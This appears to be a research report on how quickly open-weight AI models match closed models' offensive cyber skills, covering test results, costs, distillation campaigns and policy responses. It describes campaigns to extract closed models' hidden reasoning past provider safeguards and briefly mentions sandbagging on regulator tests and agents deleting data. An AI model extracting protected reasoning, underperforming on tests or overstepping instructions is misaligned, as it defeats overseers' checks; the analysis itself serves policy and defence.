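On the simulated network, the open models were further behind. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at security even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged by five months on short tasks and by more than seven on a long attack. Small differences in reliability adding up over many steps would explain the larger lag,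 but AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

From these results, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. One possible reason is that open developers were learning from closed models' output. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

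The more serious limitation was that GLM-5.2 had matched models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in attack skill that AISI had ever seen. Its result did not show how soon an open model would match those two models.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July, had not caught up either. In a joint British and American test reported by NIST, it reached step 17 of the attack on the same network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, it failed to run its own commands using any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so with 20 of them on average.

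The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. An attacker using the public versions would have faced those safeguards, so the scores overstate the closed models' practical advantage to attackers.

### What other researchers found

Open models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed models in attack skill, according to a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. The study measured each model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best closed models of February 2026 had a time horizon of about three hours, and this horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

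Since the lag and the doubling time are equal, the open models' horizon should be half as long as the closed models':

3.1 hours × 2^(−5.7/5.7) = 1.55 hours

If the horizon had kept doubling every 9.8 months, its average pace since 2019, open models with the same lag would have had about two-thirds of the closed models' horizon. As progress speeds up, a constant lag puts open models further behind in what they can do.

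The number of tokens allowed per task had a larger effect than the lag. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. That is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up for a lag of 5.7 months by giving an open model several times as many tokens. Two studies with different token limits could also report different lags for the same pair of models, unless both models gain equally from extra tokens.

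The research group Epoch AI has estimated the lag in several subjects. Its overview page, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, lists these results:

| Subject | Published | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---:|
| General ability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Attack and other security skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

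The security estimate combines several tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* names GLM-5.3 as the best open model on that index. If we count back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August, we get January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

Anthropic's researchers place GLM-5.3 closer to the most capable models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and says that GLM-5.3 can do this too. GLM-5.3 came out four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger of an open model because it sells a competing closed one, but GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox independently support the claim.

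Both estimates could be right. Fasano and colleagues look at whether an open model can do a certain kind of work at all, while Epoch's index reflects how well it does across many tasks. An open model can build a complete exploit and still fail far more often than the first model that built one.

### Do public tests make open models look better?

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones, because developers can train on the benchmark tasks or very similar ones. Developers of open models have a strong reason to do this, since published scores attract users. The large companies that sell closed models also have more paying customers, so they see more problems that no benchmark covers. An open model could therefore match a closed one on a public test and still do worse on unfamiliar work.

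Private tests can have the opposite bias, making a model's lag look longer than it is. To keep their tasks secret, testers often have another company run a Chinese developer's model instead of using the developer's own service. If that company sets the model up badly, it scores lower than it should.

Kimi K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, which is public, but got 60% as far as the best American models on AISI's simulated network. This doesn't fit the idea that public tests overstate what open models can do. The type of task seems to have mattered more here than whether the test was public. But these are two tests of one model, so they can't rule out that public scores are too favourable in general.

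### An open model reaches the level of June

By the end of the year, an open model had matched a closed model from after the April jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the best closed models of June 2026, although Anthropic has since built better ones.

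Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life, a small corporate network, in three of ten runs, and Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed Zero Energy, the hardest network.

Ten runs per model are too few to show that the two models are equally good. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. But the results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 was reliable on this network while Kimi K3.1 Pro was not.

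Going by the release dates, the lag would be just under five months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own service on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November.

- 9 June to 23 October: 136 days, or 4.5 months
- 9 June to 4 November: 148 days, or 4.9 months

The relevant figure is 4.9 months for someone who wants a copy that no company can monitor or withdraw. The choice of starting point affects the result more. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on security benchmarks. If Mythos Preview could have done equally well on the new networks, the count should start from its announcement on 7 April, which gives 6.9 months.

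Either figure is within the range of 4 to 7 months from July, and AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while open models have become more skilled. Closed models have also improved, and Martin reports that two newer ones from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that at some point in 2027, open-weight models will match the best closed models of late 2026.

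### The price of an attack

AISI's July study also compared the cost of a full run of 100 million tokens on the 32-step network at the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Cost of a full run |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

An attacker could pay for 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, though this helps very little if every run stalls at the same step. The low price is more useful for work the model can already do well. On the narrow tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

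The $42 for each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro needs some care. If it covers only the runs that succeeded, an attacker on Doing Life would also have to pay for the failures. With three successes in ten runs, and failed runs costing the same, the real price of a success would be

$42 / 0.3 = $140

This is still low compared with the roughly $1,000 of computation that GLM-5.3 needed for each attack on Firefox. The difference is partly because AISI's experts build weaknesses into their networks and arrange them into a route an attacker can follow, whereas nobody had built such a route into Firefox.

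At these prices, anyone willing to rent hardware is limited more by what an open model can do than by the cost of running it.

### Open models are not small models

Every lag so far is for a large model. The table shows how much memory each model's parameters would take up at 4 bits per parameter, and how many 24 GB consumer graphics cards would be needed to hold them.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 24 GB cards |
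|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 744 billion | 372 GB | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | about 750 billion | 375 GB | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.7 trillion | 850 GB | 36 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026), for comparison | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |

A person with one graphics card could not run any of the four open models that led these security tests. They have to wait for a much smaller model to reach the same level, and two studies suggest how long that might take.

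In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Epoch AI lists no newer estimate, but its later scores allow a rough check. On its general index, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scored 144.9, while OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. The margins of error are several points wide, so the Qwen model may or may not have caught up with o3. These scores are roughly consistent with a lag of a year.

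The same scores show how little size mattered on general tests. Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, scored 148.2, only 3.3 points more than the small Qwen model. The best closed models of February 2026 scored about 156. Both open models were therefore well behind the closed ones, and fairly close to each other. (Epoch tested a version of the Qwen model that Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy on a home computer might do slightly worse.)

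Puri, of the American research organisation RAND, looked at model size instead of time. For each date, Puri calculated the 25th percentile of the sizes of open models that beat a given score. For an average score of 35% on six tests, that size fell tenfold in a year. Puri found similar trends on each test.

These tests cover following instructions, reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge, but not security or programming. Even the best model in the collection averaged only 52%. Puri warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on such tests, which would make small models look more capable than they are.

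### When could a small model attack as well as Mythos 5?

Neither trend comes from security tests, and the two give very different dates when applied to attack skill. If Epoch's estimate holds for attack skill, a model that fits on a consumer graphics card would match Mythos 5 by June 2027, a year after Mythos 5's release.

RAND's trend starts from the size of an open model that has already reached that level. If the size needed falls tenfold each year, the time until it drops from N parameters to 40 billion, the upper limit for a small model, is

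t = log₁₀(N / 40 billion) years

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the wait would be log₁₀(70), or 1.85 years, until September 2028. That is 15 months later than Epoch's estimate suggests. For GLM-5.3, which is smaller, the wait would be 1.27 years, until about November 2027, but the resulting small model would only be as good as GLM-5.3.

The calculation assumes that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as small as a model at its level can currently be, which may be wrong. Its developers may have chosen its size for other reasons, such as covering general knowledge or languages. A model trained mainly for security could be smaller from the start. But attacks on unfamiliar systems may depend on broad knowledge that a small model can't hold.

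A few results allow a direct check of Epoch's one-year estimate on security tasks. On CyberGym, the small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 54.5%, while GPT-5, released a year earlier, scored 22.0% on a sample of the tasks. Different test conditions may explain part of the difference, but it is large enough that the estimate looks plausible for this kind of work.

However, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, nobody had published a test in which a small model wrote complete exploits that matched Mythos Preview's takeovers of Chrome's browser engine or GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Small models therefore lag by at least eight months at writing complete exploits, and the lag is still growing.

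The lag for small models therefore depends on the task. It is a year or less for triggering known flaws. For complete exploits, it could be slightly over a year or several years, and the general trends are not enough to tell which.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs on who holds an advantage. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone can reach a higher level for the same money, including the companies that spend the most. Those companies can therefore stay ahead even as their older abilities spread.

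A simple model shows why. Suppose a model's performance P grows with the logarithm of the computation that went into it, adjusted for efficiency:

P = log₁₀(E × B)

Here B is the budget and E is the efficiency of its use. A company with a budget of $1 billion leads a group with $1 million by log₁₀(1,000), or 3 units. If efficiency doubles, both gain 0.3 units and the lead is still 3. Both the small group and the large company can now do things they couldn't do before.

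Between July and December 2026, open models' attack skill rose from roughly the level the best closed models had reached in February to the level they had reached in June. Over the same months, the best closed models learned to complete a network that both Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had failed to complete, so open models remained about as far behind.

Greater efficiency only partly explains the wider access. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on the later stages of training. The newer model is no smaller and no easier to run. People gained access to its skill because one company paid for the training and published the result. Publication can spread a skill immediately to everyone who can rent the hardware, while the access effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe works gradually, as each developer's costs fall.

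The effect on access is easier to see in small models. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, is much better at triggering flaws than the small Qwen model from four months earlier, and users don't need better hardware to run it.

Whether the performance effect protects anyone depends on what defenders do with their lead. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But defenders must also repair each flaw and install the repair on every affected computer. If they find a flaw one month after a closed model appears, take two months to repair it and need another three to install the repair everywhere, the job takes six months. With a lag of five months, some computers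 will still be exposed when an open model can find the same flaw.

A bank that scans its software with the latest closed model may stay ahead of attackers who use older open ones. But a small clinic that hasn't updated its server in three years gains nothing from better closed models, and each new open or small model can make that server easier to attack.

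## How much of the spread comes from copying closed models?

Chinese developers very probably trained their models on large amounts of text generated by closed American models, and this probably helped. Nobody has measured how much, and the evidence that it improved their models' attack skills is mostly indirect. However, an OpenAI experiment suggests that the reasoning a model writes during ordinary programming and defensive work can make a student model better at attacks.

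Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek made the open-weight models that came closest to the closed ones in 2026's security tests, and the US government accuses all three companies of copying. Evidence that they copied does not prove that copying improved their models, or that it made the models better at attacks, but people often argue publicly as if it did.

### What the accusers have published

The accusations began before 2026. According to Just Security, a law and security policy site, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024.

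Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, gave detailed numbers for three companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools |

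MiniMax, another Chinese developer, accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and the much better-known DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign in progress. MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

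In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 came out two weeks later, so Xian argued that Moonshot would have had to train a leading model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Counting from 9 June, when Anthropic announced Fable 5, gives about five weeks. Either period is far too short to build K3 from nothing, but it could be long enough to add a final round of training on Fable 5's answers. Xian's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but it is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable 5's output.

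In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI.

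Some details in this advisory don't fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on the list. DeepSeek later updated both models, which could explain some of the entries, but not GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not come out until August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that anyone may download. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model learned from which, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

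On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from 4,000 users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but did not know whether all of it was connected. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

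The peak came more than a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so most of this activity can't have contributed to the launch version. It could have contributed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, but OpenAI has not shown that it did.

China's Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. American companies do learn from Chinese models. NVIDIA trained on reasoning traces from Kimi K3, and Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot publishes those models' parameters, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and its terms forbid the use it complains of. Several of the experts Shen quotes objected that nobody owns the copyright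 in a model's output, which matters for whether copying is theft but not for whether it happened or worked.

Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in making these accusations because they sell rival models, and Anthropic has long supported limits on China's access to advanced chips. Outsiders also can't inspect the companies' account records. Still, the two companies, which compete with each other, and three agencies describe similar behaviour, and some evidence from China supports them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also cites an interview in which a former engineer at the Chinese company ByteDance seemed to confirm that the practice is widespread. This evidence makes it very likely that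 large-scale copying took place, even if particular attributions are wrong.

### Are billions of tokens a lot?

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1, gives 14.8 trillion tokens for basic training. Five billion copied tokens would be only 0.03% of that. But they would be more than three-quarters of the worked examples used to fine-tune R1, which came to about 6.4 billion tokens, according to an Epoch AI estimate that CNAS cites. Copied text could therefore supply most of a later stage of training, when a model learns to reason or to work as an agent, but it can't replace basic training.

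CNAS uses a much larger estimate from Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that this exceeds R1's fine-tuning set by orders of magnitude, even when divided among the three companies.

That conclusion doesn't hold for all three. Lambert's estimate implies roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If the average was the same for every company, the totals would be as follows:

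| Company | Estimated tokens from Claude | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot AI | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |

DeepSeek's share is smaller than the set it used for R1, and only MiniMax's is clearly more than ten times as large. (Anthropic counted only the campaigns it detected, and only those against Claude.)

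Much of this text may not have come from Claude at all, because an agent resends the whole conversation with each request. If MiniMax's exchanges were single requests in sessions like SERA's, with about 35 requests and 7,700 new tokens each, they would amount to

13 million / 35 ≈ 370,000 sessions

370,000 × 7,700 ≈ 2.8 billion tokens written by Claude

This is at least 40 times less than the estimate in the table, but it is still a lot of training material. Ludwig and colleagues used fewer sessions to train their student models for software repair, and small models have learned attack skills from far fewer.

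The number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of what a developer can gain. A few thousand sessions on one type of task may teach a model more than billions of tokens of general conversation. The two-day peak of 16,000 requests in OpenAI's account is another example. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, notes that these requests were attempts, not successes. If every request had produced a complete trace, the collection would have been tiny compared with the others, but about as large as those that improved small models at contest problems.

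The student's developer also needs computing power to train on the closed model's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, says the result depends partly on how many outputs the developer obtains and partly on the computing power available for training.

### Did copying make the models better?

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to Chinese AI. CNAS similarly argues that the Chinese companies are capable and operate in a fiercely competitive market, so copying would be a remarkable mistake if it didn't help them.

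This would be more convincing if copying were expensive. A training session with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 47 cents in Shen, Tormoen and colleagues' accounts for SERA. At that price, MiniMax's 370,000 sessions would cost about $170,000:

370,000 × $0.467 ≈ $173,000

Even if the real cost were twenty times higher, it would be less than $4 million, while CNAS estimates that the training runs needed to measure the effect would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company could sensibly spend $4 million on a modest improvement, so copying shows that companies expect some benefit, but not that they depend on it.

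CNAS has two better arguments. First, Epoch AI tested publicly available distilled models and found meaningful gains on some benchmarks, which agrees with the many experiments on small student models. Second, China's industry for selling expert-written data and practice environments to AI companies is less developed than America's, so Chinese developers may be getting this material from American models instead.

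None of this measures the effect of copying on a leading Chinese model. As CNAS acknowledges, measuring it would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied text, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing American and Chinese models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models do relatively well on SWE-bench Verified and worse on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Copying could produce this pattern, because programming skill may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on programming because customers pay for it.

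Lambert is more sceptical about copying through reinforcement learning, which needs something to judge the student's attempts. The analyst Ben Thompson had written that distillation was now happening at this stage. Lambert replies in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Chinese developers are not using Fable 5 or other top models as teachers for this, because it would cost too much and the judgements are too unreliable to help greatly. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, but Lambert argues that this doesn't prove a substantial effect. The objection doesn't apply to the simpler method of collecting a teacher's solutions and training on them, which costs far less.

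### Other ways to catch up

Chinese developers are weakest in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. This shortage gives them a strong reason to copy, since learning from a teacher's text takes much less computation than finding the same solutions by reinforcement learning. But they also benefit from falling training costs. A developer that reaches the leader's level six months later can use methods that did not exist when the leader began, and already knows that the level is attainable.

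Talent can make up for some of the missing hardware. CNAS lists China's engineers, energy and data among the resources that let its companies compete, and Shen reports that some experts credited Kimi K3's success to its technical innovations. But the effects of talent and copying are hard to separate, because choosing what to copy and training on it well require skilled engineers.

Many developers also distil from their own models, as DeepSeek did when it combined its specialist models into V4. This can explain how one company's model acquires many skills and how small models get skills from large ones, but not where the teachers' skills came from. DeepSeek says its specialists acquired theirs through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and either stage could use text from another company's models, for example as worked solutions or as tasks to practise on.

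Copying and a developer's own work can therefore reinforce each other. If a model needed imitation to become good enough to learn from practice, some of its later improvement depends on the copied text, even though the developer paid for all the practice.

### Can copied reasoning pass on attack skills?

OpenAI tested copying from a closed model in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two versions of one student model. One learned from the short summaries of the teacher's reasoning that OpenAI shows its users, and the other from the exact reasoning. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

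日本時事新聞 gives the scores on two security tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a complete exploit. The student models in the next table could use up to about 520,000 tokens, weighted by type.

| Test and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact reasoning | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
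| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |

Training on the teacher's exact reasoning produced the better student in all four comparisons. Although the teacher's work was defensive, the student got further on a test of building exploits. A provider could therefore pass on attack skill through permitted work, even if it refuses every request to attack something.

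In the same figures, a developer's own reinforcement learning raised scores more, in every case, than learning from exact reasoning instead of summaries did. On ExploitBench, it added 12.3 points to the student that had learned from summaries and 15.7 points to the one that had learned from exact reasoning. On SEC-bench Pro, it added 29.1 and 25.1 points respectively. The student with summaries and reinforcement learning also beat the one with exact reasoning alone on both tests.

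How much credit the reasoning deserves depends on the order in which one counts. On ExploitBench, the lowest score is 13.9% and the highest 36.0%, a difference of 22.1 points. If we credit the exact reasoning first, it accounts for 6.4 points and reinforcement learning for the other 15.7. If we credit reinforcement learning first, it accounts for 12.3 points and the reasoning for 9.8. The share due to the reasoning is

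6.4 / 22.1 = 29% or 9.8 / 22.1 = 44%

On SEC-bench Pro, the two figures are 32% and 21%. When the two kinds of training affect each other, no single percentage of a model's attack skill comes from copying, even with all the data.

The advantage also disappeared when the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the one trained on the copied reasoning scored 13.6%. Perhaps the second student had learned to reason at length and reached the limit before finishing, as happened to small students trained on a few thousand contest solutions. If so, an attacker would need to pay for long sessions to benefit from the copied reasoning.

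The experiment compares one kind of teacher text with another, but not with using no teacher or training the student on its own successful work, so it doesn't measure how much distillation contributed in total. It used one student and one training method, and OpenAI says it will test others. ExploitBench rewards partial progress, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean more finished exploits. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its models' reasoning secret, and this result helps justify that secrecy (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

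### Did the leading open models get their attack skills this way?

The experiment shows what copying could do for a model like GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, but doesn't measure its actual effect. The accusations contain little about attacks. Anthropic lists reasoning, coding, tool use and similar skills. The US agencies' lists for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun include software engineering, mathematics and customer service, but no attack skills. Copying general programming ability could still have helped with attacks, since the newer small models that are better at long software tasks are also better at triggering flaws.

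The accusation against Z.ai comes closest to directly linking copying to the spread of attack skill. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, one of the two models behind the big jump in attack skill that spring. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Epoch AI then used it to build working attacks on Firefox. The dates are consistent with Z.ai having trained GLM-5.3 on GPT-5.5's output, and its statement that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 through further training doesn't rule this out.

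But GPT-5.5 may not have been good enough at writing exploits to explain all of GLM-5.3's success. In Lee and Brumley's test, it escaped the protected area of Chrome's browser engine on only one of 41 flaws. Claude Mythos Preview was much better at this, but Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations, so Z.ai could not have sampled it through an ordinary account. Either GLM-5.3 learned the rest from another model, or Z.ai's own training took it beyond what it had copied. This argument is only rough, because Chrome and Firefox are different targets.

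The amount of copying doesn't track attack skill across companies either. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot and more than 80 times as many as DeepSeek, yet Moonshot and DeepSeek, unlike MiniMax, made some of the strongest open models in the British and American security tests. What the companies copied, which models they started from and how they trained them afterwards must have mattered more than the number of exchanges. Anthropic's counts end in February, before the closed models' largest gains in attack skill, so later copying may have followed a different pattern.

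### From closed models to small ones, at second hand

Small models can gain skills copied from closed models even if their developers never use a closed model. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company has absorbed skills from American models, others can distil them from its open models. Developers anywhere, including hobbyists and university researchers, can do the same.

The small attack models of 2025 and 2026 learned from models made by companies that the US agencies accuse of copying closed models. DeepSeek's models taught the Cyber-Zero students and the small privilege-escalation model. The Feyospace students learned most reliably from the models of three such companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

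If text from closed models made these teachers better at attacks, some of that improvement has probably reached models that run on a home computer. Going through an open model may even make the transfer easier, because it explains its work at length and anyone can read its full reasoning. But the small models' skill also comes from the training that the open model's developer did itself and, for some small models, from their own reinforcement learning.

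People have already downloaded these open teacher models, so developers could keep using them to train small models even if nobody could copy any more output from closed ones.

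## What could limit the spread or its harm?

Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but companies and governments can delay the next one, make it less capable, or make software harder to attack. Protecting closed models and testing open ones before release may delay the spread by some months. Fixing software flaws faster probably does more against small models, because it works no matter who trained the attacker's model or where it runs.

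### Limits on computing power

Several governments use computing power as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model may count as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (single additions or multiplications). US export controls restrict sales of the most powerful chips, partly to prevent misuse of advanced models.

Small models usually fall below such limits. A common estimate of the computation in training is

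C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. A dense model with 27 billion parameters, trained on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3, would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the European limit. Teaching an existing model takes far less. One published collection of 35,140 agent sessions contains 1.29 billion tokens, so a single pass through it with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

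6 × 32 billion × 1.29 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about one forty-thousandth of the limit.

Lowering the limit enough to stop harmful campaigns would also block ordinary work. Puri estimated the computing power needed to run phishing, disinformation, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters, basing the size of each campaign on a real case. Ten V100 processors, an old Nvidia type that sells second-hand, would be more than enough for any of them. Puri then measured five kinds of ordinary work: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each needed more computation than any of the harmful campaigns.

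Puri did not simulate attacks on software, which can take much longer sessions than writing phishing emails. But the small privilege-escalation model ran in 8 GB of memory and cost a fifth of a cent per success, so at least some attack work would also fall below any practical limit.

Regulatory thresholds based on training compute could still cover the large open models that teach small ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 104 billion active parameters, would cross the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. A regulator could then require tests of the teacher, but not of the students that other people train from it.

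Puri would rather judge models by testing what they can do. A regulator would need skilled staff to keep updating the tests, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

### Protecting the teachers

The provider of a closed model can make the model harder to copy by hiding its reasoning. Besides the obvious commercial reason for doing this, the Frontier Model Forum gives a safety reason: a model distilled from a closed one can keep strong coding skills while learning little of the closed model's safety training.

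OpenAI strengthened its protections against model distillation in 2026 and tested them with automated attacks that adapted to its defences. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) gives the share of attacks that extracted protected reasoning.

| Reasoning the attack was after | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
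| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At the old rates, someone who made 16,000 attempts, the number at the peak of the July campaign against OpenAI, would get between about 3,700 and 8,600 pieces of reasoning. At the new rates, they would get between 32 and 144. Collecting 486 pieces, the number of sessions that improved the CTF-Dojo students, would now take at least 54,000 attempts. Someone determined could still make that many, but OpenAI would have far more chances to notice. The company says it already acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

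These are OpenAI's own tests, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seem to work right after distillation fail once the student is trained further. OpenAI's experiment is more encouraging for the defence, since the student that had seen exact reasoning kept its lead after reinforcement learning when it had enough tokens to use. But that training was light, and a rival company could do much more.

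Hiding the reasoning has a drawback for honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Without it, a customer may notice only after the agent has deleted something. The provider can still monitor the full reasoning, so hiding it from customers shifts some of the supervision to the provider.

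People who copy models are also hard to find. Frontier Model Forum points out that every common way of collecting a model's output also has harmless uses, such as grading another model's answers. A single company may also not see all the requests to a model. CNAS notes that customers can use the same closed model through its developer or a cloud company, and that Amazon's cloud service promises not to share their requests with the developer. Privacy rules also limit how far companies can exchange live information about suspicious accounts, although OpenAI shares signs of known campaigns with other providers.

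### What the US government has done about copying

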